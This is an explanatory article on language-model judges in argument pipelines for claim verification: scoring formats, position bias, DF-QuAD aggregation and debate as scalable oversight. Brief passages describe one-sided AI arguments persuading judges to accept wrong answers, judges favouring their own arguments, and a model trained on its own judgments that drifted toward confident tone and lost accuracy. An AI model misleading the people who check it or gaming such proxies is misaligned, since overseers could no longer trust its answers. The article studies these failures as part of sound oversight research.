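# Stronger language models as judges of arguments, and how much of their accuracy reaches the final answer

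## What the judge does in an argument pipeline

An argument pipeline is a system that decides whether a statement, called the claim, is true by having language models argue about it. One or more models, the generators, write arguments for and against the claim. The judge, which can be the same model or a different one, assesses the arguments, and the system turns these assessments into a verdict. Researchers build such systems to check factual claims and to supervise AI models whose work people find hard to check on their own.

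When a language model directly labels a claim true or false, nobody can reliably see how it reached that answer. Even if the model writes out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting), the written steps may not match the process that produced the answer. In some argument pipelines, a reader can inspect each argument and the weight it received, and changing either can change the verdict.

The judge's role in this work has two sources. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue over a question in front of a human, who picks the winner. The proposal relies on the conjecture that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used language models as judges. When GPT-4 graded the answers of chat assistants, it agreed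 with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

### One claim through four stages

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline called ArgLLM and illustrates it with the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". Direct questioning and chain-of-thought prompting both give the answer False. The pipeline, running on the open-weight model Mixtral, uses more steps than either method.

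It first uses separate prompts to ask the model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may reply "N/A" for either side if it finds nothing convincing. In the Kepler example, the supporting argument is that his works were once controversial, and the attacking argument is that precise historical records are lacking. The claim is the root of a tree, and the two arguments are attached to it by a support link and an attack link. A deeper version adds a supporter and an attacker for each argument, making seven nodes including the claim.

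The model then reads each argument alongside the claim and rates its confidence that the argument makes a compelling case. The supporting argument gets 85% and the attacking argument 70%. Neither is impressive in the shortened form that the paper prints, because a book can be controversial without any country banning it, and missing records are weak evidence. These ratings become base scores of 0.85 and 0.70, which are the arguments' scores before the pipeline accounts for anything that supports or attacks them. The claim also needs a base score, and the designer can either fix it at a neutral 0.5 or use the model's confidence in the claim itself.

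The third stage combines the scores using a fixed formula, the aggregation rule, which starts from the claim's base score, raises it for support and lowers it for attack. No model takes part, and the same numbers always give the same result, here 0.75. From a neutral start, two arguments with these scores would have raised the claim only to 0.575. The published figure therefore implies that the base score was about 0.7 and that the arguments added less than 0.05. A base score that high seems at odds with the answer of False that direct questioning produced.

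Last, the pipeline applies a threshold. It labels any claim that scores above 0.5 True, including the Kepler claim. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited the task and did not tune it. A claim with a neutral base score and two equally rated arguments stays at exactly 0.5, which ArgLLM labels False. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same four stages but labels such a claim True. Freedman and colleagues do not give the correct label for the Kepler claim, so the example shows how the pipeline works but not whether its answer was right.

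Since the third stage is plain arithmetic, a user who disagrees with a score can change it. In another of the ArgLLM examples, the pipeline wrongly rejected a claim because the judge had scored a fallacious attacking argument at 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to True, the correct answer.

Mixtral both wrote and scored the Kepler arguments. The original ArgLLM design used one model for both tasks, but the four stages don't require this. A designer can use a different model for the second stage and leave the rest unchanged.

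### Scoring, comparing, deciding

The simplest way to use a judge is to have it score arguments one at a time, as Mixtral did, with one model call per argument. But the judge scores each argument in isolation, so a 0.7 for one may not mean the same as a 0.7 for the next. Zheng and colleagues, who treated single-answer grading and pairwise comparison as separate methods, expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

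Comparing arguments requires less of the judge than scoring them. In *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads a claim with one supporting and one attacking argument and reports which is stronger, or that they tie. It compares every supporting argument with every attacking one, so two arguments on each side need four comparisons and three on each side need nine. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches, converts the wins and losses into a strength for each argument. In its standard setting, ART averages this strength with the score the judge gave the argument alone, and feeds the average into an ArgLLM-style aggregation rule.

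A judge that reads a debate has a larger job, because it delivers the verdict itself. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. Any weighing of points happens inside the judge, without base scores or a formula, so a user cannot correct individual scores.

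Debate formats differ in how much freedom they give the participants. Some assign each debater a side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let one model propose and defend a solution to a problem, while a second model, the critic, examines it and says whether it agrees, and why. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The standard comparison condition is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. (Some papers use "debate" for something else again, a round of discussion among several models followed by a vote. That arrangement has no judge.)

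One model can do several of these jobs. Ng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score arguments in their own tree-based pipeline and, in another system they ran for comparison, read three-round debates and give a verdict on the claim. A bad score for one argument passes through the formula and may leave the verdict unchanged, whereas misreading a debate directly affects the verdict because the model gives it itself.

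### Stronger than whom?

In work on claim verification, the judge is usually the most capable model in the system. Ng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score arguments from three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Wadhwa and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to judge arguments from generators as small as 3 billion parameters. Both judges date from 2024. One reason for using a separate judge is that a model may judge its own arguments too leniently, which Wadhwa and colleagues call self-affirmation bias. Zheng and colleagues looked for similar favouritism among models grading chat answers but had too little data to settle the matter. A more capable separate judge may also recognise an invented fact that the generator treated as true.

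Research on oversight reverses this relation by deliberately making the judge weaker than the debaters, because the experiment stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems that outperform them. Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain how a weaker judge might succeed. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but if two copies of the program play on from that position to the end, the novice can count the score and see who won. Experimenters now often use a small language model as the judge. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater was better than the judge at solving the tasks unaided. The gap was widest on a set of abstract logic puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

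Anyone who has a strong judge can skip the arguments and ask it about the claim directly, so the question is whether the pipeline does better than the judge alone. A weak judge is chosen to do poorly on its own, and the experiment tests whether arguments from better-informed models can make it more accurate.

### Three sets of claims

Much of the evidence on argument trees comes from three test sets that Freedman and colleagues made out of older collections of questions.

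TruthfulClaim derives from the 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote for *TruthfulQA* to catch models repeating popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They tried the first batch on GPT-3, a leading model at the time, and discarded questions that it consistently got right. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checkers' mistakes, but the last few percentage points of accuracy on this set are still hard to interpret.

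StrategyClaim comes from StrategyQA, a set of questions by Geva and colleagues that take several steps of reasoning over ordinary knowledge. One example, from the title of their 2021 paper, is "Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?" To answer it, you have to recall when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, then compare the dates.

MedClaim draws on the medical board examination questions that Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 12,723 of which are in English. A typical item describes a patient and offers several answers, one of which is correct. MedClaim attaches the background information to the claim, so the model must decide whether the claim holds given those facts. The other two sets present statements without background information.

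In every case, Freedman and colleagues had language models rewrite the question and a candidate answer as one self-contained statement, then checked and corrected the results by hand. The statement is true exactly when the answer is right. The researchers did this because the models they tried did poorly at assessing question-and-answer pairs in their original form.

Each main test set holds 500 claims, 250 true and 250 false, so guessing scores about 50%, and so does always answering yes. At this size, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a lead of one or two points on a single set means little. Wadhwa and colleagues use converted claims from the same three sources, but keep the names TruthfulQA and StrategyQA for two of the sets.

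### Judge-alone accuracy, pipeline accuracy and shortfall

Judge-alone accuracy is how often the judge is right when someone asks it about the claim directly, with no arguments from other models. Pipeline accuracy is how often the final output of the whole system is right. The difference between them is the shortfall:

shortfall = judge-alone accuracy − pipeline accuracy,

in percentage points. If the pipeline beats its judge, the shortfall is negative.

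Papers on argument pipelines often emphasize how much accuracy improves when a stronger judge replaces a weaker one. That improvement can be large even when the pipeline remains much less accurate than the stronger judge answering directly. In the ART experiments on StrategyClaim, the small model Mistral-7B wrote the arguments. Accuracy was 58.4% when Mistral-7B also judged them and 70.0% when Llama 3.3 70B did, a gain of 11.6 points. But Llama 3.3 70B was right 81.0% of the time when asked directly, so the pipeline still fell 11.0 points short. Switching judges closed roughly half of the gap between the self-judged pipeline and the stronger judge's direct accuracy. Someone who wanted only correct answers and had access to the larger model would have done better to ask it directly.

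In a tree where the judge scores only the arguments, its knowledge can affect the verdict only through its scores for what the generators wrote. If neither side mentions the fact that settles the claim, the judge's knowledge of it cannot affect the verdict. The text can also mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded an elementary mathematics problem because the answers it was grading misled it, although it solved the problem correctly when asked separately. The pipeline does not always lose accuracy, however. On TruthfulClaim, one version of the pipeline by Ng and colleagues reached 83.7%, 3.5 points more than GPT-4o mini alone (80.2%).

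The shortfall also depends on the judge's prompt. Llama 3.3 70B scored 82.4% on the StrategyClaim questions with chain-of-thought prompting and 81.0% without it, and using the higher score increases the shortfall in the example to 12.4. Ng and colleagues report the better of the two scores, which is the stricter test for a pipeline.

When a debate is about a proposed solution, the claim is "this solution is correct", and a judge working alone sees the problem and the solution but no speeches for or against. Elasky and colleagues measure how well the judge does this and also how often it can solve the problem itself, which may be harder than checking a finished solution. For the judge's verdicts they report macro-F1, which scores performance on correct and incorrect solutions separately and averages the two. Under plain accuracy, a judge that approves everything would score well whenever most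 solutions are correct. Like much of the debate literature, they mainly compare debate with consultancy, but a gain over consultancy does not imply a negative shortfall. A one-sided defence can persuade a judge to accept wrong answers it would have rejected alone, so a debate may beat consultancy without improving on the verdicts the judge reaches from the solution alone.

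## Asking the judge about an argument, and how well strong and weak judges answer

In an argument tree, the judge can influence the verdict only through what it reports about each argument, so the designer has to choose the question carefully. The designer decides whether to ask for a score or a comparison, which qualities to name, what to show the judge besides the argument, and in which order to present two arguments. Researchers mostly test judges by comparing their answers with human ratings of how good an argument is. However, a judge might match those ratings without giving scores that raise true claims and lower false ones, which is what a pipeline needs.

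### A number, a label or a comparison

The most direct way to ask a judge about an argument is to request a numerical score, as in ArgLLM. The judge can then give both sides a low score when neither has a good case. But the judge isn't told what separates a 70 from an 80, and its scores can bunch together at one end of the scale. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) uses a judge that compares arguments instead of scoring them, to avoid this bunching.

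Verbal labels give each level of a scale a stated meaning. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had language models rate debate speeches from 1 to 5, with a verbal label for each point, according to how far they agreed that a speech was a good opening speech in support of its topic. Human raters had already answered the same question about the same speeches, so the researchers could compare the two sets of answers. To use such labels in a tree, the designer has to map them to numbers, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The equal spacing is a guess, since the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may be larger or smaller than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but the aggregation rule will treat the two steps as equal. With only five levels, many arguments will also get the same score.

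A judge can compare two arguments without using a scale. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, favour comparison because people choose the better of two arguments more easily and consistently than they score one. But comparisons can require more calls. A tree with three supporters and three attackers needs six calls for individual scores, nine for comparisons across the two sides, and eighteen if the judge sees each of those pairs in both orders. Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. Both of the Kepler arguments in the ArgLLM example were weak, and a judge comparing them could still have picked one as the winner. ART keeps some information about absolute quality by also using individual scores.

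None of these three groups tested the same judge on the same arguments in more than one format. The case for comparisons therefore rests largely on experience with human raters, and it remains unclear how much comparisons improve a model judge's accuracy.

### Which qualities to name

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues list 15 criteria in their prompt, taken from a taxonomy that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. The criteria fall under logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how well an argument helps to settle the disagreement). The logic criteria include whether the premises are relevant to the conclusion and whether they are worthy of belief, which is the criterion closest to factuality. The rhetoric criteria include persuasiveness and clear language, which covers ambiguity.

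Relevance and factuality matter most in a pipeline that decides factual claims, because an irrelevant or false argument gives no reason to believe the claim, even if it is well written. Ambiguity is also worth asking about, because a vague sentence can be true on one reading and support the claim only on another. Asking about persuasiveness is risky, since a skilled writer can make a persuasive case for a falsehood. The ArgLLM question, whether an argument makes a compelling case, lets the judge reward either the facts or the writing.

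It is less clear that a longer list of criteria improves the answers. Ocampo and colleagues compared a short prompt, which asks only which argument is logically (or rhetorically, or dialectically) stronger, with one that spells out the criteria under each heading. They call the longer version chain-of-thought prompting, but the model could output only "A", "B" or "Tie", with no written reasoning, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of listing the criteria. With the longer prompt, agreement with human choices barely changed for Llama 3.3 70B, from 52.3% to 52.4%, and fell from 42.7% to 37.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

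Asking for a separate verdict on each quality may not separate the qualities either. In the experiments of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the judge gives one verdict each for logic, rhetoric and dialectic, and one overall. Where it named an overall winner, it chose the other argument on each aspect in at most 1.2% of pairs. Logical arguments may also tend to be persuasive, or the judge may form one impression and repeat it, which is easy to do when it gives all four verdicts in the same reply. In the second case, a designer who used only the logic verdict would still be letting persuasiveness affect the result.

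Telling a judge to ignore a quality has limits too. The same prompt tells the judge to disregard length beyond what the criteria require, but during training the smaller judge still tended to prefer the longer of the competing answers, and the researchers had to subtract a length penalty from its scores.

When Sternlicht and colleagues required models to justify their ratings, most of the larger models' ratings moved slightly closer to the human ratings. Some of the smaller models' ratings moved further away, possibly because their longer replies more often broke the required format.

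### Whether the judge sees the parent claim

A judge can't tell whether an argument is relevant without knowing what it is supposed to support or attack. ArgLLM shows the judge the claim, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show it the dilemma and the question, and Sternlicht and colleagues show it the debate topic. Ocampo and colleagues showed only the two arguments, so the models had to guess the issue from the text. In a deeper tree, some arguments respond to other arguments. For those, the judge needs to see the argument they respond to and whether they support or attack it. If the judge sees only the root claim, a good attack on an attacking argument looks irrelevant, or even seems to be on the wrong side.

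A judge that sees the claim may score an argument by whether it already believes the conclusion, which is a reason to hide the claim. If the judge is well informed, this bias could raise pipeline accuracy, because the scores would partly reflect its knowledge of the answer. But the scores would then no longer describe the arguments, and a reader inspecting the tree would learn little about why the claim passed. None of the four groups compared the two conditions on the same arguments. Showing the judge the parent claim seems the better default, since relevance is one of the main things a judge can contribute.

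### Both orders, and pairs that stay unresolved

Many models favour either the first or the second argument they are shown. Ocampo and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models 13,952 pairs of arguments from an online debate portal. Human raters had chosen the first and the second argument about equally often. When asked about logic with no examples in the prompt, Mistral-22B chose the second in about 90% of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge in ART, chose the first in 60% of pairs and the second in 37%. Adding examples to the prompt can increase this bias. Mistral-7B, when given examples, chose the second argument 95% of the time for logic and the first 85% of the time for rhetoric.

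Showing each pair twice, with the arguments swapped, can reveal a judge's preference for a position. If the judge picks the same argument both times, the pair is resolved. If its choice changes with the order, or it returns a tie, the pair is unresolved. Repeating the same prompt does not reveal this preference. Mistral-7B gave each pair the same label in all three runs, so it was perfectly reliable by that measure.

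De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured how often this happens with two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, a model family from 2026. The smaller judge, called 4B, has 4.5 billion effective parameters, and the larger has about 31 billion. They tested both on 15,000 pairs of arguments, 1,000 on each of 15 topics, from IBM-ArgQ-30k, a collection of arguments with crowdsourced quality scores. An argument's score is the weighted share of raters who judged it positively, and the higher-scoring argument in each pair counts as the human choice. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the rows above them.

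| | Gemma 4 4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human choice, resolved pairs only | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Unresolved pairs | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Resolved in agreement with the human choice, share of all pairs | 52.2% | 71.8% |
| Agreement over all pairs, half credit for unresolved ones | 69.0% | 77.1% |

On resolved pairs, the two judges' scores differ by less than two points. This comparison favors the smaller judge, because each judge is scored only on the pairs it resolved, and the 4B model may have left many of the harder ones unresolved. Over all pairs, with half credit for unresolved ones, the larger judge leads by about eight points. Almost all of the unresolved pairs were ones where the judge's choice changed with the order. The 4B judge declared a tie in only 3.6% of pairs, and the 31B judge in 0.4%.

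Counting unresolved pairs as ties is reasonable when the arguments are close, but it causes problems when one is clearly better. Where the human scores differed by no more than 0.25, even the resolved verdicts were barely better than guessing, at 55.0% for the 4B model and 57.1% for the 31B model, so a tie loses little information. Where the scores differed by more than 0.75, the 4B model changed its choice with the order in 22.7% of pairs, compared with 2.6% for the 31B model. A tie from the 31B model therefore usually means that the arguments were close, while a tie from the 4B model often means that it missed a difference people found obvious.

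Suppose a tree has one supporter and one attacker, the claim has a neutral base score, and the arguments' strengths come only from comparing them. A tie then leaves the claim at 0.5, which ArgLLM labels False. If the tie rates from IBM-ArgQ-30k carried over, the 4B judge would tie on a third of all claims and the 31B judge on about a ninth. On a test set with equally many true and false claims, half of these default labels would be right by luck, and the other half would be true claims labeled False. With three arguments on each side, about three of the nine comparisons would tie under the smaller judge and one under the larger, so the remaining comparisons could still decide the claim.

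Judging each pair in only one order halves the number of calls but hides verdicts that depend on the order. If swapping the arguments would change the verdict, the judge still returns a winner, and nothing in the output distinguishes that verdict from a sound one. If the order is random, half of these verdicts will match the human choice. If the supporting argument always comes first, a judge biased towards the first position will push claims towards True across the whole test set. A designer who can make only one call per pair should at least randomise the order.

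### How closely larger judges match people

The larger Gemma model was better mainly because its choices depended less on the order of the options. Other studies, which used older models and different measures, found more mixed effects of model size.

In the data that Ocampo and colleagues used, one crowd worker had compared each pair on logic, rhetoric and dialectic. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to these labels when its prompt included three worked examples from the same topic, and it still matched only 52.9% of them. Always giving the most common label reached about 47%. Part of the disagreement comes from ties, which the human raters declared in about 16% of pairs and Llama in about 2%. That difference alone accounts for at least 14 points. And with a single rater per pair, nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with the first, so the score a perfect judge would get is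 unknown. (The researchers also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, a statistic meant to correct for chance agreement. Random answers scored 0.286 on their version, where one would expect a value near zero, so that figure looks better than it is.)

The Bradley–Terry model was used to turn the comparisons into rankings. Llama's ranking had a correlation of 0.477 with the human one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Size helped some model families more than others. With its best prompt, Llama 3.1 8B reached 46.6% agreement, about six points below the 70B Llama model. Qwen2.5's agreement rose only from 49.6% at 7B to 50.8% at 72B, though the larger model's ranking was clearly closer to the human one. Mistral-22B, which tended to choose the second argument, still matched about 43% of the labels even though its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the human one, so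 a judge can match many labels while barely distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones.

Sternlicht and colleagues had better human data. They took 631 debate speeches on 76 topics, averaging about 614 words, each rated by 15 people. Human experts delivered 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems, including GPT-2 and IBM's Project Debater, produced the rest. The researchers compared the ratings from 23 models with the average human rating, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau-c. Larger models generally agreed more closely with people, and models below 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. But some of the most advanced models tested, such as the reasoning model o3, did poorly.

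That result could mean that o3 is bad at judging speeches, or that it noticed weak reasoning that the human raters overlooked. A correlation with human ratings cannot distinguish the two, because every disagreement counts as the model's error. There is also no answer key for a proposal such as "We should further exploit genetic engineering". The raters scored the speech, and an expert debater can give a good opening speech for either side.

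The stronger judges ranked the speeches in roughly the same order as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts an average of about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with individual raters better than Llama 3.1 70B did on the scores themselves, but worse on the ranking. If a pipeline feeds scores into a formula, their level matters as well as their order. An equal drop on both sides may largely cancel out, but a drop that depends on who wrote the argument will not. This could affect systems such as the one by Ng and colleagues, where several different models supply the arguments.

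The strongest judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. Judges from other model families did the same, so a bias toward their own writing cannot fully explain the result. The researchers collected no human ratings of the new speeches, so it is unknown whether people would agree. But a model that writes this well can produce fluent arguments for both sides of a claim, which leaves the judge with fewer superficial clues about which side is right.

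### Working out who answered whom

A judge that reads a debate also has to work out which points answer which. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, using 19 debates from DebatePedia, an encyclopedia of arguments for and against, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. They gave four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, only the text of the arguments in order, and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They computed the reference ranking with an aggregation rule called QuAD, giving every argument a starting score of 0.5 regardless of its content.

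With a plain request, the models' rankings of the DebatePedia arguments had an average rank correlation of only 0.11 with the formula's. This rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three debates with the links worked out step by step. The models also became much better at naming the links, which suggests that the examples helped them recognize the structure. Longer debates were harder. With the same prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for the act of the play with 11 arguments, but 0.33 and 0.28 for the acts with 39 and 33.

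Order mattered here as well. Rearranging each debate without changing any of the links lowered Llama 3 70B's score on DebatePedia from 0.45 to 0.34, even with the best prompt. With the plain prompt, the models ranked short arguments more accurately than most longer ones, but the worked examples largely removed that difference. Larger Llama models did better than smaller ones, but DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 685 billion parameters, did worse on DebatePedia than all four general-purpose models, partly because it often broke the required output format.

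These numbers measure how well a judge tracks which arguments attack which, a narrower skill than judging the arguments. Since every argument starts at 0.5, a false statement that nobody attacks keeps that score, and a true one with two attackers loses most of it. A judge that recognised the false statement and marked it down would move away from the reference ranking. A judge needs this tracking skill in a debate, though it can follow every exchange perfectly and still believe the wrong debater. It doesn't need the skill in an argument tree, because the links are explicit and the formula handles them.

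### From good arguments to true conclusions

Agreement with human ratings rules out some failures, such as always picking the second argument, which would make a judge bad at both ranking arguments and deciding claims. A judge that recognises relevant, well-supported arguments should also, plausibly, tend to favour the true side, because true claims usually have better evidence behind them. This tendency is weaker when the generators invent convincing evidence or write a poorer argument for the true side.

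De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the 4B model to test their expectation that a model which argues well would also judge well. For each of 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels, the model wrote eight competing arguments, compared them in pairs itself, and learned to write more like the winners. Its judgments were reasonably good to start with, agreeing with human ones on 78.5% of resolved pairs. Training made the model more decisive on a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, where the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But its accuracy at picking the correct moral of a fable from five options dropped from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's slanted account of a situation somewhat more often.

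Human ratings would not have exposed the loss, because the model's agreement with people stayed at about 82% on pairs it could resolve both before and after training. It left more pairs unresolved after training (47.3%, up from 33.5%), so its steadier verdicts on dilemmas did not carry over to comparing arguments. The model's own writing changed most in tone. It used words like "must" and "should" much more often, and the judge's preferences rewarded these words more than any other feature of style the researchers tracked.

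This evidence comes from a small model and concerns morals, which are fairly different from factual claims. Training also puts far more pressure on a judge than a single use does, because the writer keeps adapting to whatever the judge rewards. Still, the model got worse at a task with correct answers even though it continued to agree with people about arguments.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Really Judge?* that ordinary multi-agent debate hides how well a model judges, because the transcript keeps growing and the outcome drifts towards a majority vote. Their framework, tested on tasks that have correct answers, keeps only the best-supported rationale for each candidate answer, so that the model has to choose on the merits. In reasoning tasks, models had some ability to tell a valid rationale from a flawed one, but it broke down easily under pressure. In knowledge tasks,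 they tended to accept plausible misinformation. A judge can find a flawed step by reading the reasoning, but an invented fact can be well written and relevant, so the judge will mark it down only if it knows better. Before relying on a judge for factual claims, a designer should therefore test it on claims with known answers, including false claims supported by well-written arguments.

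## Turning the judge's scores into a verdict

An aggregation rule is the fixed formula that computes an argument tree's verdict from the judge's scores. The choice of rule can determine whether sensible scores lead to the right answer. ArgLLM, ART and MArgE all use a rule called DF-QuAD by default, which operates on a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework.

### The framework and the formula

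A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments (including the claim), a set of attack links, a set of support links, and a base score from 0 to 1 for each argument. "Bipolar" refers to the two kinds of link and "quantitative" to the scores. A link cannot be both an attack and a support. Freedman and colleagues also require the links to form a tree, so that every argument has exactly one path to the claim.

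Antonio Rago and colleagues published DF-QuAD in 2016. The name stands for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". The calculation starts at the ends of the tree, where an argument with nothing attached to it keeps its base score, and works towards the claim. For any other argument, the formula combines the strengths of its supporters, v₁ to vₙ, into a single number:

combined support = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

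It combines the attackers in the same way. A side with no arguments gets 0. The formula then adjusts the argument's base score, b, using combined support, s, and combined attack, a:

- if s > a, strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a)
- if a > s, strength = b − b(a − s)
- if s = a, strength = b

If support leads by 0.2, for example, the argument's score moves a fifth of the way from its base score to 1, and if attack leads by 0.2, it moves a fifth of the way to 0. The result therefore stays between 0 and 1.

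The combining step uses the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. One supporting argument scored at 0.6 gives combined support of 0.6, a second with the same score raises it to 0.84, and a third raises it to 0.936. Each argument adds less than the one before, but even one that only repeats another argument raises the combined support.

In a deeper tree, an argument can lose strength because other arguments attack it. Suppose an argument against the claim has a base score of 0.9, and a single argument with a strength of 0.5 attacks it. Its strength falls to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the formula uses 0.45 to calculate the claim's strength.

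Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and that raising the score of an opposing argument never increases it. A user who corrects a score therefore knows which way the claim's strength can change, though the proof doesn't guarantee that it will change.

### How much the claim's own score counts

If the designer fixes the claim's base score at 0.5, the formula reduces to

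strength = 0.5 + 0.5(s − a).

This is above 0.5 exactly when combined support is larger than combined attack, so the verdict depends on which side is ahead, not by how much. If the generator produces an argument for the claim and none against it, the claim passes even when the judge scores that argument at only 0.05. Ng and colleagues justify the neutral start as a way to keep a prior opinion of the claim from biasing the outcome. Even if the judge would confidently rate the claim itself as false, that rating doesn't directly affect the result.

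Alternatively, the judge can score the claim as well as the arguments, which gives the claim a base score b. The opposing side then needs a minimum lead to change the verdict that b alone would give. A claim that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.5 when 0.9 − 0.9(a − s) = 0.5, so attack (a) must lead support (s) by more than 0.444 to bring it below the threshold. Support needs the same lead to raise a claim from 0.1 to above 0.5. In general, the lead needed is the distance between b and 0.5, divided by the larger of b and 1 − b. It is 0.167 for a base score of 0.6 and 0.286 for 0.7.

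These thresholds are often hard to reach with one argument on each side. In the Kepler example, support led by only 0.15, which changes the verdict only if the claim's base score is between about 0.41 and 0.5. With a lead that small, the final score is mostly the judge's own score for the claim, slightly adjusted. This may explain why scoring the claim raised MArgE's accuracy by about 13 points on average, since that score adds the judge's direct assessment of the claim.

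The judge's base score for the claim still has limited weight. Even if that score is 1, the maximum, the attacking side overturns the claim when it leads the supporting side by more than 0.5. A single attacking argument scored at 0.6 can do this if there is no supporting argument.

### Three middling arguments against one good one

Suppose the claim is "Bats are blind" and the generators write three supporting arguments: most bats find their way by echolocation, many have small eyes, and they hunt in the dark. All three are roughly true and seem relevant, so the judge gives each 0.6. The only attacking argument is that bats have working eyes, which refutes the claim, so the judge gives this argument 0.9.

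Combined support is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. Combined attack is 0.9, because there is only one attacker. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.036 = 0.518, so the pipeline labels it True. With only two of the supporting arguments, combined support would have been 0.84, and the claim would have scored 0.47 and failed.

The judge made no obvious mistake here. It scored the refutation well above everything else, but under the formula three middling arguments together outweighed it. Weaker arguments can do the same in larger numbers. It takes four scored at 0.5, or seven at 0.3, to outweigh an attacker scored at 0.9.

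If the judge first scores the claim itself and gives it 0.1, the same arguments raise the score only to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.036 = 0.132, and the claim is correctly rejected. The verdict is correct because of the judge's initial score, since the arguments still move the score in the wrong direction.

Whether this can happen depends on how the pipeline builds its tree. The original ArgLLM attaches at most one supporter and one attacker to each argument, so neither side can win at the claim by numbers alone. In MArgE, each of three models writes up to three arguments about the claim and decides whether each one supports or attacks it, so the first layer can hold up to nine arguments, possibly eight of them on one side.

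*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several formulas that treat numbers differently from DF-QuAD and could replace it in a pipeline. The table applies four of them to the bat example, with any damping parameter set to 1.

| Formula | How it combines the arguments on one side | Claim starting at 0.5 | Claim starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | Product formula above | 0.518 | 0.132 |
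| Euler-based | Adds the strengths | 0.664 | 0.205 |
| Quadratic energy | Adds the strengths | 0.724 | 0.503 |
| Euler-based, top argument only | Takes the strongest | 0.453 | 0.078 |

The two formulas that add strengths make the problem worse, because three arguments at 0.6 count as 1.8 against 0.9. Quadratic energy passes the claim even when the judge gave it a starting score of 0.1. The refutation wins from a neutral start only under the last formula. But that formula counts three independent pieces of evidence as no stronger than the best of them, so it is poorly suited to claims supported by several partial clues.

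ARGORA gives some idea of how often the choice of formula matters. In this system, several copies of a model each propose an answer to a question, then support or attack one another's reasoning. Each answer is the root of its own tree of arguments, and the system picks the answer with the highest final strength. On 198 graduate-level science questions, with GPT-4o mini in every role, compared with using the base scores alone, DF-QuAD corrected 12 wrong answers and made 10 right answers wrong. Quadratic energy, applied to the same arguments and scores, corrected 15 and made 6 wrong. But Jin and colleagues picked the best formula for each test set after seeing the correct answers, so a designer can't tell from these results which one to use on new questions.

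### Pairwise contests in ART

ART keeps DF-QuAD but uses the results of its pairwise contests to adjust the scores that go into it. From those results, the Bradley–Terry model assigns each argument a strength, θ, such that

probability that argument i beats argument j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

An argument with a strength of 0.6 should therefore beat one with a strength of 0.2 in three contests out of four. ART starts with equal strengths and adjusts them repeatedly until they fit the recorded wins and losses, scaling them so that those attached to the same parent add up to 1. It then blends each strength with the argument's individual score:

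blended score = (1 − λ) × individual score + λ × θ.

Wadhwa and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in the standard version. Setting λ to 1 removes the individual scores, and setting it to 0 removes the contests and turns ART back into ArgLLM.

With the contests, a decisive refutation can still defeat a claim. ART normally uses equal numbers of supporters and attackers, but the same calculation works for the bat example. If the argument that bats can see wins all three of its contests, its Bradley–Terry strength is 1 and the supporters' strengths are 0. Blending gives it a score of 0.95 and lowers each supporter's score to 0.3. Combined support is now 0.657, and the claim fails with a score of about 0.35.

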